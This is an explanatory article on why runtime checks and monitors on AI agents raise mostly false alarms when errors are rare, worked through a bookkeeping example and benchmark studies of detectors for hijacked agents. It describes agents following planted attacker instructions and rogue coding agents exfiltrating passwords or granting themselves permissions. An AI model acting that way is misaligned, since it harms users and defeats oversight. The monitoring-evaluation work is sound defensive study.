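# Base Rates and the Precision of Runtime Checks on AI Agents

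## Runtime checks and the four ways they can turn out

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task on its own. It reads documents, calls other software, writes records, and uses the results to decide what to do next. A runtime check is any test that runs while the agent works and either passes or flags an action the agent has just taken or is about to take. Companies add these checks because agents make mistakes, and some mistakes, such as paying the wrong account or deleting a folder, are hard to undo. A check can also be wrong, either by passing a bad action or by flagging a good one. Most working agents take far more good actions than bad ones, so a check has many more chances to flag a good action than to miss a bad one.

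Suppose an agent keeps a company's books and writes 10,000 ledger entries a week. Each entry is a step, meaning one action or output of the agent. A run is the whole sequence of steps for one task, such as booking a batch of supplier invoices. Other writers call the record of a run a trace, a trajectory or a transcript. hamel.dev, a site with guidance on testing language-model products, warns that vendors of monitoring software don't agree on what a "trace" is.

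### What a check looks like

The simplest check is a coded assertion, a rule that a programmer writes down, such as "debits must equal credits" or "no two entries may carry the same invoice number". *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small programming language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to pause and ask the user. Rules can fire before an action, when something changes in the agent's surroundings, or when the agent finishes. A transfer to a non-relative is usually fine, but this rule flags it anyway, and the flag is a false alarm if the user wanted to make the payment.

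A trained classifier is a statistical model that programmers fit to past cases. For the ledger, they could collect old entries that accountants had marked right or wrong, and train a model to score each new entry by how much it resembles the wrong ones. A $40,000 entry under office supplies would presumably score high, even though nobody wrote a rule about office supplies.

A language-model judge is a second model that receives the entry, the invoice behind it and a written instruction, and outputs whether the entry matches the invoice. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* gives a simple example, in which a second model checks whether a request to a customer-support agent is maths homework. If it is, the program blocks the request before the agent starts.

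These designs fail in different ways. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* covers the graders that developers use to test agents before release, but the weaknesses it lists also apply to runtime checks. Coded tests are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they can reject valid answers that don't fit the expected pattern. For example, a rule that requires eight-digit invoice numbers will flag every invoice from a supplier who uses nine. Model judges handle variety better, but they are not deterministic, so the same entry might pass one day and be flagged the next.

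### The four outcomes

An entry is either wrong or correct, and a check of any design either flags it or passes it. Suppose 100 of the week's 10,000 entries are wrong.

| | Entry is wrong | Entry is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check flags it | 85 caught errors | 198 false alarms | 283 |
| Check passes it | 15 misses | 9,702 correct passes | 9,717 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Statisticians call the four cells true positives (caught errors), false positives (false alarms), false negatives (misses) and true negatives (correct passes). "Positive" here just means that the check went off. Five measures come out of the table:

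| Measure | How to compute it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (π) | wrong entries ÷ all entries | 100 / 10,000 = 1% |
| Sensitivity | caught errors ÷ all wrong entries | 85 / 100 = 85% |
| Specificity | correct passes ÷ all correct entries | 9,702 / 9,900 = 98% |
| False-reject rate | false alarms ÷ all correct entries | 198 / 9,900 = 2% |
| Precision | caught errors ÷ all flags | 85 / 283 = 30% |

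Sensitivity is also called recall or the true-positive rate, precision is also called positive predictive value, and the base rate is also called prevalence. The false-reject rate is 1 minus specificity.

Sensitivity, specificity and the false-reject rate are each calculated within one column of the first table, so each describes how the check treats either wrong entries or correct ones. Precision is calculated across the top row, which combines both columns, so it depends on how many of the entries were wrong to begin with. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015) stress in *STARD 2015*, the reporting standard for studies of medical tests, that a test's sensitivity and specificity also vary with the setting and the patients. The column measures for a check can likewise change when an agent moves from domestic invoices to foreign ones.

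### Two quantities called "false positive rate"

The check produced 198 false alarms, which is 2% of the 9,900 correct entries and 70% of the 283 flags. People call both percentages the false positive rate.

The difference matters to anyone buying or running a check. Suppose a vendor quotes a false positive rate of 2% for a check that catches 85 errors a week. The accountants will get 198 false alarms a week if the vendor means 2% of correct entries, but about two if the vendor means 2% of flags.

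Tornado forecasts published in 1884 by a forecaster named Finley show the same problem. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a page from an Australian weather-research collaboration, gives the counts. Finley forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times, so 72% of his alarms were false. But he raised a false alarm on only 72 of the 2,752 occasions without a tornado, or 2.6%. Overall, 96.6% of his forecasts were correct, though a critic pointed out that never forecasting a tornado would have scored 98.2%. Likewise, the ledger check gets 97.9% of entries right, while a check that never flagged anything would get 99%.

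The terminology has still not settled. The Japan Meteorological Agency defines the false alarm *ratio* as false alarms divided by all alarms, but adds that some people divide by the total number of cases instead. Dividing by all cases gives 1.98% in the ledger, nearly the same as the false-reject rate, because almost all entries are correct. *False alarms and close calls*, on American storm warnings, uses false alarm *rate* for the share of warnings that were false. The confusion was persistent enough that the journal *Weather and Forecasting* printed a *Corrigendum* (2009) titled "False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?", which also noted that the layout of a two-by-two table was the reverse of the standard one.

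These terms are also used inconsistently in medicine and statistics. Linn and Grunau (2006), in *New patient-oriented summary measure of net total gain in certainty*, use "fpr" for the share of healthy people who test positive and "FPR" for the share of positive results that are false. In one of their worked examples, fpr is 9% and FPR is 74%. The statistician David Colquhoun had used "false discovery rate" for the share of claimed discoveries that are false, but in a 2015 reply to critics, *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)*, he wondered whether "false-positive rate" would have been the better name. By contrast, the review *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* keeps the two terms strictly separate, using "false-positive rate" for the share of actual negatives that a system flags (in the ledger, the share of correct entries) and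 "false discovery rate" for the share of flags that are false.

Rewording won't fix this, so it is sensible to ask what the 2% is a percentage of. The false-reject rate is the percentage of correct steps that are flagged, while one minus precision is the percentage of flags that are wrong.

### What counts as one case

The numbers also change with the unit of counting. Suppose the 10,000 entries come in 500 runs of 20, and the company treats a whole run as suspect if the check flags any entry in it. A run of 20 correct entries gets through only if all 20 pass. If false alarms strike independently, the chance of that is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. So a false-reject rate of 2% per step becomes 33% per run. (Real false alarms tend to bunch, since the supplier with odd invoice numbers sets off the same rule again and again, and bunching brings the 33% down.)

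Precision can move in either direction, depending on how the wrong entries are spread:

- If the 100 wrong entries sit in 100 different runs, 20% of runs are wrong. The check flags about 90 of those and about 133 of the 400 correct ones, so precision per run is 40%. Roughly five of the 90 are lucky: the check missed the real error and went off on a correct entry in the same run.
- If the agent misread one exchange rate at the start of each of five runs, and so got all 20 entries wrong in each, only 1% of runs are wrong. The check flags all five, along with about 165 of the 495 correct runs, and precision per run is 3%.

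The step-level table is the same in both cases, with a precision of 30%. The exchange-rate case is plausible because agents build on their own earlier output, and Anthropic notes that mistakes can therefore propagate and compound.

Counting single actions, such as tool calls (requests that the agent sends to other software), gives another set of numbers. The agent may look up an invoice, convert a currency and post the result to write one entry, so a check on tool calls has three chances per entry to raise a false alarm. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, tool checks run on every call to the tool they guard, while output checks run only on the last agent in the workflow, so a team that adds up the flags from both has no clear denominator for the total. Some systems deliberately work at two levels. In *AutoSpec* (2026), which learns safety rules for agents, the rules fire on single events,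 and a second definition combines those firings into a verdict on the whole trace. This is a fine design, but you can infer little about the error rate at one level from the error rate at the other.

### What makes a step wrong

Every figure so far assumes that somebody knows which 100 entries are wrong. The check can't establish this, because its verdicts are what is being evaluated. Bossuyt and colleagues define three terms from medical research that are useful here. The index test is the test under evaluation, the target condition is what it should detect, and the reference standard is the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present. The target condition should be stated first, because sensitivity depends on it. A rule that looks for duplicate invoices will have very low sensitivity if the reference standard counts every kind of bookkeeping error, but perhaps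 near-perfect sensitivity if it counts only duplicates.

There are a few possible reference standards for the ledger. One is the state of a database after the agent has finished. In Anthropic's example, an agent announces "Your flight has been booked," but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. The equivalent for the ledger is whether the recorded amount agrees with the bank statement. This check takes little effort and is hard to dispute, but a bank statement doesn't show whether a dinner belongs under travel or entertainment.

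Another is a replay, where an engineer runs the logged inputs through the step again, or through a trusted calculation, and compares the results. Replays work well for steps with a single right answer, like a tax computation, but badly for steps where a language model could give several acceptable answers, because its output varies between attempts and a different result may not be an error.

A human reviewer, here an accountant, can also look up the invoice and decide. Anthropic rates human graders as the gold standard for quality, but slow and expensive. It considers a task clear enough to grade if two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict. If two accountants can't agree on whether a laptop repair is maintenance or equipment, it's unclear which column of the table that entry belongs in. Reviewers should preferably give their verdict before seeing the check's, which could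 strongly influence them. The STARD list of items to report includes whether assessors had access to the test's results.

None of these is certain to match the truth. *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* explains that when a medical study can't determine the condition with certainty, it can only measure how well the test and the reference standard agree. An apparent error may therefore be a flaw in the reference. For example, Anthropic describes a test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 had to book a flight. The model found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the user a better result, but failed the test as written.

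Some teams use recipients' reactions to flags as their reference. Abseil, a Google site on software engineering, defines an "effective false positive" in automatic code checks as any reported issue on which the developer took no positive action after seeing it. By this standard, a correct warning that developers ignore because it is confusing is a false positive, while an incorrect warning that prompts a welcome clean-up isn't. This is a reasonable measure of whether people find a check worth having, but it can't reveal misses because developers react only to issues the tool has shown them.

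### Thresholds and operating points

The trained classifier gives each entry a score, say between 0 and 1, and the check flags the entry if its score reaches a threshold that someone has to choose. Each threshold results in a particular sensitivity and false-reject rate, and this pair is the check's operating point.

Suppose a threshold of 0.8 produces the table above, with 85% sensitivity and a 2% false-reject rate. Lowering it to 0.5 might raise sensitivity to 95% and the false-reject rate to 10%. The company would then catch ten more errors a week but get 792 more false alarms. Lowering the threshold can never reduce either number, so operators have to weigh errors caught against false alarms. A coded assertion usually has one operating point, unless it contains an adjustable figure ("flag anything above $10,000"). The same is true of a judge that answers only yes or no, though operators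 can get more operating points by asking it for a score, or by asking it several times and counting votes.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual one-number summary of all the operating points. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-reject rate at every threshold. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong entry has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Joining the two operating points above and the bottom-left and top-right corners of the plot with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.96.

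Since the definition takes one entry from each pile, AUROC stays the same whether 1% or half of all entries are wrong. That makes it useful for comparing detectors on different datasets, but it doesn't show what share of the flags will be false. The detector with an AUROC of 0.96 produces flags that are 70% false at the stricter threshold and 91% false at the looser one. Two detectors with equal AUROC can also differ sharply at false-reject rates below 2%, because that region makes up only a small part of the area under the curve.

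## Why rare errors make most alarms false

At the looser of those two thresholds, the ledger check catches 95 of the week's 100 wrong entries. But it also flags 10% of the 9,900 correct entries, producing 990 false alarms, so an accountant who opens all 1,085 flags finds a real error in only 8.8% of them.

Now suppose the agent improves until only 10 entries in 10,000 are wrong, a base rate of 0.1%, while the check stays the same. In an average week the check catches 9.5 errors and flags 999 of the 9,990 correct entries, so its precision drops to 0.9%. The better agent saves the accountant almost no work, because there are nearly as many flags to open as before, and only about one in 106 now marks a real error.

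Stricter thresholds improve precision. Suppose the company buys a newer classifier and tries it at three operating points, A, B and C. Point A has the same error rates as the old check at its looser threshold, while B and C flag less and miss more.

| Operating point | Sensitivity | False-reject rate | Precision at 5% base rate | Precision at 1% | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 10% | 33.3% | 8.8% | 0.9% |
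| B | 80% | 2% | 67.8% | 28.8% | 3.8% |
| C | 60% | 0.2% | 94.0% | 75.2% | 23.1% |

At a 1% base rate, C is the only setting where most flags mark real errors, and it misses 40 of the 100 errors. At 0.1%, C's flags are also mostly false (about three in four).

### Precision as a formula

Write π for the base rate, S for sensitivity and F for the false-reject rate. Out of all entries, the share that is both wrong and flagged is πS, and the share that is both correct and flagged is (1 − π)F. Precision is the part of the flags that comes from wrong entries:

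precision = πS / (πS + (1 − π)F)

This is Bayes' rule. A developer can measure the chance of a flag given an error by running the check on known errors. The formula converts that into the chance of an error given a flag, which the accountant wants, once π is known. For A at a 1% base rate, πS is 0.0095 and (1 − π)F is 0.099, so the result is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.099), or 8.8% as before.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, use the same formula to estimate how detectors would perform when attacks are rarer than in the test data. They assume that S and F stay the same when the base rate changes. The table above depends on the same assumption, which could easily be wrong. An agent that improves probably stops making the obvious mistakes first. If the remaining errors are harder to spot, the check's sensitivity falls along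 with the base rate, and the right-hand column overstates how well the check performs.

### The odds form

The formula gets simpler in odds. A 1% chance of an error is odds of 1 to 99, and in general the odds are π / (1 − π). Dividing the wrong-and-flagged share by the correct-and-flagged share gives the odds that a flagged entry is wrong:

odds after a flag = π / (1 − π) × S / F

The factor S / F is the likelihood ratio. It is 9.5 for A, 40 for B and 300 for C. If the odds start at 1 to 99, a flag from A raises them to 9.5 to 99, a flag from B to 40 to 99, and a flag from C to 300 to 99, or about 3 to 1.

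The likelihood ratio is a property of the check, but the odds before the flag depend on the agent and its work. In *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*, a set of lecture slides for psychologists, Vrieze (2016) compares two clinics that use the same test. The test has a sensitivity of 87.5% and a specificity of 90%, so its likelihood ratio is 8.75. In a clinic where 1% of patients have the disease, a patient who tests positive has an 8% chance of having it. In a clinic where 25% have it, the chance is 74%.

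A flag is more likely to be true than false only if the likelihood ratio exceeds (1 − π) / π, which is 99 at a base rate of 1% and 999 at 0.1%. A and B are well below 99, and even C is far below 999.

A pass also changes the odds that an entry is wrong, multiplying them by (1 − S) / (1 − F). When A passes an entry, the chance that it is wrong falls from 1% to 0.06%, because only 5 errors remain among the 8,915 passed entries. When C passes an entry, the chance falls to 0.4%. Both figures are low largely because 99% of entries were correct to begin with.

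### The ceiling and the break-even base rate

Developers who see low precision may be tempted to work on catching more errors. That hardly helps. With perfect sensitivity, S equals 1 and precision is

π / (π + (1 − π)F)

which is a ceiling for any check with that false-reject rate. At a 1% base rate the ceiling is 9.2% for A, 34% for B and 83% for C. So if A caught every single error, its precision would go from 8.8% to 9.2%. Halving its false-reject rate to 5% would raise precision to 16%. Reviewers who want 90% of flags to be true at this base rate, from a check that catches 80% of errors, need a false-reject rate of about 0.09%, or nine false alarms in 10,000 correct entries.

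The break-even base rate is the one at which exactly half of all flags are true. There the odds after a flag are 1, so π / (1 − π) = F / S, and solving for π gives

break-even base rate = F / (S + F)

It comes to 9.5% for A, 2.4% for B and 0.33% for C. If errors are rarer than that, most flags are false.

If the only aim is to get as many verdicts right as possible, a check is better than no check when the base rate is above the check's break-even rate. Above that rate, the πS correct verdicts it gains per entry by catching errors exceed the (1 − π)F it loses by flagging good entries. Treating all 10,000 entries as correct gives 9,900 right verdicts. A gives about 9,005, B 9,782 and C 9,940, so only C is an improvement.

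Psychologists were concerned about this comparison in the 1950s. Rosen, in *Detection of Suicidal Patients* (1954), described the limits on predicting suicide and said that they apply to any infrequent behaviour or event. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, examined psychological testing more generally, including the use of test scores and patterns of answers to help diagnose and treat patients. A table of past cases often allowed accurate decisions without a test, so they held that a test must produce more correct decisions than the base rates alone. Nobody could tell whether most published tests did, because their developers almost never reported base rates. Westbury (2010), in *Bayes' Rule for Clinicians*, supplies algebraic proofs that the 1955 paper mentions but does not give.

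Vrieze's slides include a case almost exactly at break-even, from a 1998 study of the F scale in a personality questionnaire called the MMPI. With a cutoff score of 100, the scale had a sensitivity of 100% and a false-reject rate of 19%, so its break-even rate was 0.19 / 1.19, or 16%. The base rate was also 16%. Half of the positive results were true, and the scale classified 84% of people correctly, the same share as calling everyone negative would. At that base rate, a looser cutoff of 90 classified only 74% correctly. At a base rate of 45%, the looser cutoff classified 82% correctly, compared with 55% for calling everyone negative.

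A miss and a false alarm are rarely equally bad, but counting correct verdicts treats them as if they were. Paying the wrong account may cost far more than the minute an accountant spends reviewing a false alarm, so a check can be worth running even when the error rate is well below the check's break-even rate.

### The same argument in computer security

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies Bayes' rule to software that watches a computer network for break-ins. Such software resembles a runtime check more closely than a personality test does, because it examines a constant stream of mostly harmless events.

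He imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. It produces a million audit records a day, which log what users and programs do. Two intrusions happen per day, and each appears in ten records, so 20 records in a million are suspicious, a base rate of 0.002%. Suppose a detector catches all 20 and flags only one harmless record in 100,000. A third of its alarms are still false. If it catches a more realistic 70% of the suspicious records, 42% of its alarms are false. With a false-reject rate of one in 1,000, half of C's, about 98% are false even with perfect detection.

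Axelsson concluded that the false-reject rate limits an intrusion detector. He doubted that even detectors built on fixed rules could get that rate down to one in 100,000 while catching half or more of the intrusions. In the 1999 paper, he called the required rate "perhaps unattainably" low. He softened this to "perhaps in some cases" in the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000).

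The algebra is sound, but the conclusion depends heavily on the base rate, which Axelsson had to assume. He described his probabilities as subjective and asked for measurements. Checks on AI agents may not need nearly as low a false-reject rate. An agent that gets 1% of its steps wrong has a base rate 500 times that of Axelsson's hypothetical site, so a check on it could reach the same precision with a false-reject rate of about 0.5%, rather than the one in 100,000 required at the site.

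Axelsson also believed that low precision would quickly lead a security officer to ignore every alarm, even when there were few enough to investigate them all, but he didn't test this. Later researchers looked for ways to use a detector without reacting to each signal. For instance, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies.

### Why the result surprises people

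*Base-Rate Error in the Interpretation of Immunohistochemistry* describes a problem of this kind that a physician named Eddy put to an informal group of about 100 doctors. A patient with a 1% risk of breast cancer has a mammogram, and the result is malignant. Mammograms detect 79.2% of cancers and correctly clear 90.4% of patients without cancer. The patient's chance of having cancer is therefore 7.7%. Eddy reported that physicians made base-rate errors in interpreting such results.

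The natural mistake is to answer with something near 79%, which is the chance of a malignant result given cancer, not the chance of cancer given a malignant result. Meehl and Rosen had seen their own colleagues confuse the two, according to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1972) offered the more general explanation that people judge how well a case resembles an outcome and give little or no weight to how common the outcome is. An odd-looking ledger entry resembles an error, and it's easy to forget how many odd-looking entries are fine.

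The mammogram problem is easier to work through with counts. Out of 1,000 such patients, 10 have cancer, and about 8 of them get a malignant result. About 95 of the 990 patients without cancer also get a malignant result, so only about 8 of the 103 patients with that result have cancer. The percentages 79.2% and 90.4% refer to groups of very different sizes, and counts make that difference obvious. For the same reason, a weekly report that lists "95 errors caught, 990 false alarms" is harder to misread than one that lists 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

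Training doesn't reliably prevent base-rate neglect. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* found signs of it, in varying degrees, in many surgeons' answers to clinical scenarios. In one scenario, a patient has a 5% chance of a wrist fracture before a scan with 85% sensitivity and 75% specificity. A positive scan raises that chance to only about 15%.

### False alarms over a whole run

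The ledger runs have 20 steps each, but an agent that writes software might take hundreds. Suppose a run has 200 checked steps, all correct, and the check has a false-reject rate of 0.4% per step. If false alarms are independent, the chance of having none is 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 45%. The other 55% of such runs have at least one false alarm, and if every flag halts the agent, they stop unnecessarily.

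A false alarm occurs in 33% of runs at operating point C, 98% at B, and practically all at A. To keep false alarms to 5% of faultless runs, the check would need a false-reject rate of about 0.026% per step, or one in 3,900.

Some monitors combine steps this way. AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that Abbasi and colleagues tested, uses a language model to check each step and flags the whole session if the model flags any step.

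Correlation between false alarms changes how many runs have them, but not the average number per run, which is 200 × 0.004, or 0.8. If false alarms come in bunches of four, because the same odd file name trips the check four times, a run has 0.2 bunches on average and only about 18% of runs have any. The share of runs with a false alarm could be as low as 0.4%, if the check flags all 200 steps in those runs, or as high as 80%, if no run has more than one. A team therefore can't calculate this share from the per-step rate alone and has to count the affected runs.

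### A second check on flagged steps

One remedy is to send flagged steps to a second check and raise an alarm only if it flags them too. The two-stage classifier in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works this way. Suppose A screens all 10,000 ledger entries, and a language-model judge then checks the 1,085 that A flagged. Like B, the judge has 80% sensitivity and a 2% false-reject rate on ordinary entries.

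Suppose first that the two checks err independently given the truth. A's verdict then doesn't help predict the judge's, either among correct entries or among wrong ones. Their rates multiply, so the pair catches 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of errors and flags 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.2% of correct entries. The likelihood ratios also multiply, giving 9.5 × 40 = 380, and precision rises from 8.8% to 79%.

Now suppose the checks are fully dependent, so that A flags every entry the judge would flag. The pair then flags the same entries the judge would flag alone, and precision is 29%. A doesn't improve accuracy, but it saves the company from running the judge on 8,915 entries.

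| Arrangement at a 1% base rate | Caught errors | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 95 | 990 | 8.8% |
| A, then the judge, independent errors | 76 | 20 | 79% |
| A, then the judge, which repeats 10% of A's false alarms | 76 | 99 | 43% |
| A, then the judge, fully dependent | 80 | 198 | 29% |

Running A twice is worse than any of these. If A is deterministic, the second run gives the same verdict as the first, so a second flag has a likelihood ratio of 1 and precision stays at 8.8%.

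Real pairs of checks probably fall between independence and full dependence. An unusual invoice can mislead both a classifier and a language model, and two models that read the same blurred scan may misread the same digit. Vrieze warns that independent, valid tests are rare, and that the correlation between two tests may differ between people with the condition and people without it. In the ledger, full dependence on wrong entries is harmless and even raises the number of caught errors from 76 to 80, but full dependence on correct entries raises false alarms from 20 to 198. The number of false alarms therefore depends on how often the judge flags entries that A flagged by mistake. The judge's false-reject rate on ordinary entries is a poor guide to this, because A has already removed most of those entries.

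Even independent checks can't fully make up for a very low base rate. Vrieze adds a test with a likelihood ratio of 14 to the earlier one. In the clinic with a 25% base rate, a patient who tests positive on both has a 98% chance of having the disease. In the clinic with a 1% base rate, the chance is 55%.

Some developers instead raise an alarm if either check flags a problem. If A and the judge both ran on every entry and erred independently, the company would catch 99 errors and get 1,168 false alarms, for a precision of 7.8%.

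### Why AUROC hides the problem

AUROC ignores the base rate and gives very little weight to the operating points that matter when errors are rare. At a 1% base rate, even a check that catches every error needs a false-reject rate below about 1% for most of its flags to be correct. That range covers only 1% of the ROC plot's width, so it can contribute at most 0.01 to the area.

The newer ledger classifier shows how little the strip contributes to AUROC. Joining A, B, C and the two corners of the plot with straight lines gives an AUROC of 0.961. C is the one operating point whose flags are mostly true at a 1% base rate, but removing it lowers the AUROC only to 0.956, a difference few people comparing two detectors would care about.

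The loss is obvious on a precision-recall curve, which plots precision against sensitivity (recall) at every threshold. At a 1% base rate, C has 60% recall and 75% precision. Without C, the best precision on the curve is 29%.

Abbasi and colleagues found the same gap in a detector of hijacked agents, meaning agents that follow an attacker's instructions planted in an email or web page. The detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but at its chosen threshold, its precision would be 7.6% if 2% of sessions were attacked, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. Those figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 4, so the detector would have a precision of about 80% at the same threshold on test data in which half the sessions were attacks.

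A precision-recall curve drawn from that balanced data would therefore also look fine. The curve shows the problem only when it is drawn at the base rate expected in use. Redrawing it takes no new data, because the precision formula converts each point on the ROC curve into a precision at that base rate. Abbasi and colleagues do this for base rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%.

Researchers disagree about whether the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) should replace AUROC for rare events. McDermott and colleagues question the general preference for AUPRC, and Abbasi and colleagues cite them as the reason for reporting both measures. One drawback of AUPRC is that it changes with the base rate, so the same detector gets different scores on two datasets with different shares of errors. It also averages over every level of recall, including levels at which nobody would run the check. A company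 deciding whether to switch on C needs to know C's precision at C's threshold and the company's own base rate, which neither AUPRC nor AUROC provides.

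## What benchmark tests of agent monitors show

Researchers can only measure a check's error rates on runs whose outcome they already know. Most use benchmarks, which are collections of recorded or artificially generated runs, each labelled as correct or wrong. A benchmark with the same base rate of wrong runs as a good agent would contain too few of them for a useful estimate of sensitivity, so benchmark builders add many more. The extra wrong runs inflate precision but don't bias sensitivity or the false-reject rate.

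Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or abnormal agent runs. In the test sets that mixed normal runs with attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up 16.5% to 86.3% of cases. None of the evaluations varied that share, and only four gave a curve or summary that covered more than one threshold. Abbasi and colleagues found the evaluations through targeted searches up to September 2026, so they may have missed some.

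A check's measured precision depends on the share of attacks in the test set. A check with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-reject rate would have a precision of 98% if attacks made up 86.3% of the test set, and 61% if they made up 16.5%. At a base rate of 2%, its precision would be 14%.

### Hijacked agents at a 2% attack rate

Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors of hijacked agents on two benchmarks. A language model wrote the 12,536 synthetic runs in AgentDrift, which cover email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. They include 5,536 attacked runs, 4,000 ordinary benign runs, 1,500 failed attacks and 1,500 hard negatives, which are correct runs that resemble wrong ones. AgentDojo contains recordings of real models doing office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. After removing very short runs, the researchers had 2,294 hijacked runs and 392 benign ones. The detectors scored each run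 after it had finished, so the results apply to alerting an analyst, not to blocking individual actions.

The detector with an AUROC of 0.879 is a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features. Its features are how often the agent called each tool and ten others, such as the length of the run and of the tools' outputs. The researchers set its threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. On new runs, it had a sensitivity of 77.1% and a false-reject rate of 19.2%. If 2% of sessions were attacks, it would flag 203 of every 1,000 sessions, and only about 15 of those would be attacks, a precision of 7.6%. At a base rate of 0.1%, the precision would be 0.4%.

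A small neural network that reads the tool calls in order did better. Its AUROC was only 0.057 higher, at 0.936, but its precision at a 2% attack rate was about three times as high, at 23.8%, because the same rule for setting the threshold gave it a lower false-reject rate of 4.5%. It caught 68.2% of attacks, although the threshold was set to catch 80%.

### Hard negatives

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a confidential file to an outside lawyer. The run is correct, but it looks a lot like data theft. The logistic regression flagged 38.7% of AgentDrift's hard negatives and 11.8% of its ordinary benign runs. A check's overall false-reject rate is a weighted average of two such rates:

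F = (1 − h) × F(ordinary) + h × F(hard)

Here h is the share of hard negatives among correct runs. In the AgentDrift test data, h is 225 out of 825, or 27%, which gives the overall rate of about 19%.

Changing h alone changes the precision a lot. At a 2% attack rate, Abbasi and colleagues found a precision of 11.7% when all the correct runs were ordinary, 7.6% with the benchmark's mix, and 3.9% when all of them were hard negatives. With the benchmark's mix, lowering the base rate from about 3.2% to 1% would also reduce precision from 11.7% to 3.9%. So a team that knew its attack rate exactly, but not its mix of correct runs, could still be wrong about precision by a factor of three. AgentDrift's builders chose the benchmark's 27% share of hard negatives. If that share were 5%, precision at a 2% attack rate would be 10.7%.

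In some runs, somebody planted an instruction but the agent didn't carry it out. These failed attacks don't count as hijackings under the benchmark's definition, but the logistic regression flagged 21.8% of them. A security team might want to know about attempted attacks, in which case it wouldn't consider those flags false alarms. Abbasi and colleagues scored failed attacks separately, so readers can decide whether to count the flags as false alarms.

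### A near-perfect score that doesn't show a solved task

One detector in the same experiment looked almost perfect. It is a classifier that weighs the words in the full text of a run, including tool outputs. It had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift and flagged none of the 825 correct test runs. (Even so, its true false-reject rate could be as high as 0.4%, which would put its precision at about 77% at a 2% attack rate.)

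A problem with AgentDrift is that each category of run has its own template. The text "2026" appears in 74.2% of the benign training runs and 84.8% of the failed attacks, but in only 4.6% of the successful attacks and none of the hard negatives. There is no reason to expect an attack on a real company to omit the year. Removing all digits from the text lowered the AUROC by no more than 0.001, which means that many other words must also have revealed the category.

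AgentDojo has a similar weakness. Five fixed attack phrases appear in 99.6% of its hijacked runs and in none of its benign ones. A rule that searches only for those phrases has an AUROC of 0.998. But the phrases also appear in 94.7% of the runs in which the attack failed, so the rule mostly detects that someone planted an instruction, whether or not the agent obeyed it.

When the researchers trained the word classifier on AgentDrift and applied it to AgentDojo, its AUROC fell to 0.520, about chance level, and it flagged nothing at its original threshold. This seems like strong evidence that it had learned AgentDrift's wording and little about hijacking.

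### Model judges and written rules

AlignmentCheck, the released monitor that uses a language model, performed much better on AgentDojo. It is part of Meta's LlamaFirewall toolkit. The model receives the user's request and the agent's actions, but not the tool outputs, and checks whether the latest action pursues a goal the user didn't set. It wasn't trained on either benchmark, but Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, so the results there may somewhat overstate its performance.

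With the open model Llama 3.3 70B, AlignmentCheck had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo. Its built-in decision rule flagged 90.0% of hijacked runs and 17.3% of benign ones, which implies a precision of 9.6% at a 2% attack rate. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88.3% of hijacked runs and 3.8% of benign ones, which implies a precision of 32.0% at the same attack rate. The 95% interval for that precision is wide, from 20.3% to 59.1%, largely because only about 15 of the 392 benign runs were flagged. Some of those false alarms occurred because Claude refused to answer, which it did 174 times on AgentDojo, and AlignmentCheck treats an unusable answer as a flag. Leaving out the refusals lowers the false-reject rate from 3.8% to 2.8%.

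On AgentDrift, the order of the two models reverses. Claude flagged 31.3% of the correct runs, with a precision of 5.4%, and Llama flagged 22.1%, with a precision of 7.3%. A Llama 3.3 model also wrote the AgentDrift runs, so familiarity with the text may have helped Llama.

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) compared a model judge with written rules as checks on coding agents. A run is rogue in this benchmark if the agent departs harmfully from its assigned task, for example by copying passwords to an outside server or giving itself extra permissions. Language models wrote the runs from a catalogue of 127 incident patterns. The main test used 108 rogue runs and 108 clean ones. The checks had to judge each step before the agent executed it, and one flagged step was enough to flag the run.

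The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini with a structured prompt, flagged 103 of the rogue runs and 6 of the clean ones, for a sensitivity of 95.4% and a false-reject rate of 5.6%. Felicia and colleagues calculated that its precision would be 60% at a base rate of 8.1%. At a base rate of 1%, the same sensitivity and false-reject rate give a precision of about 15%.

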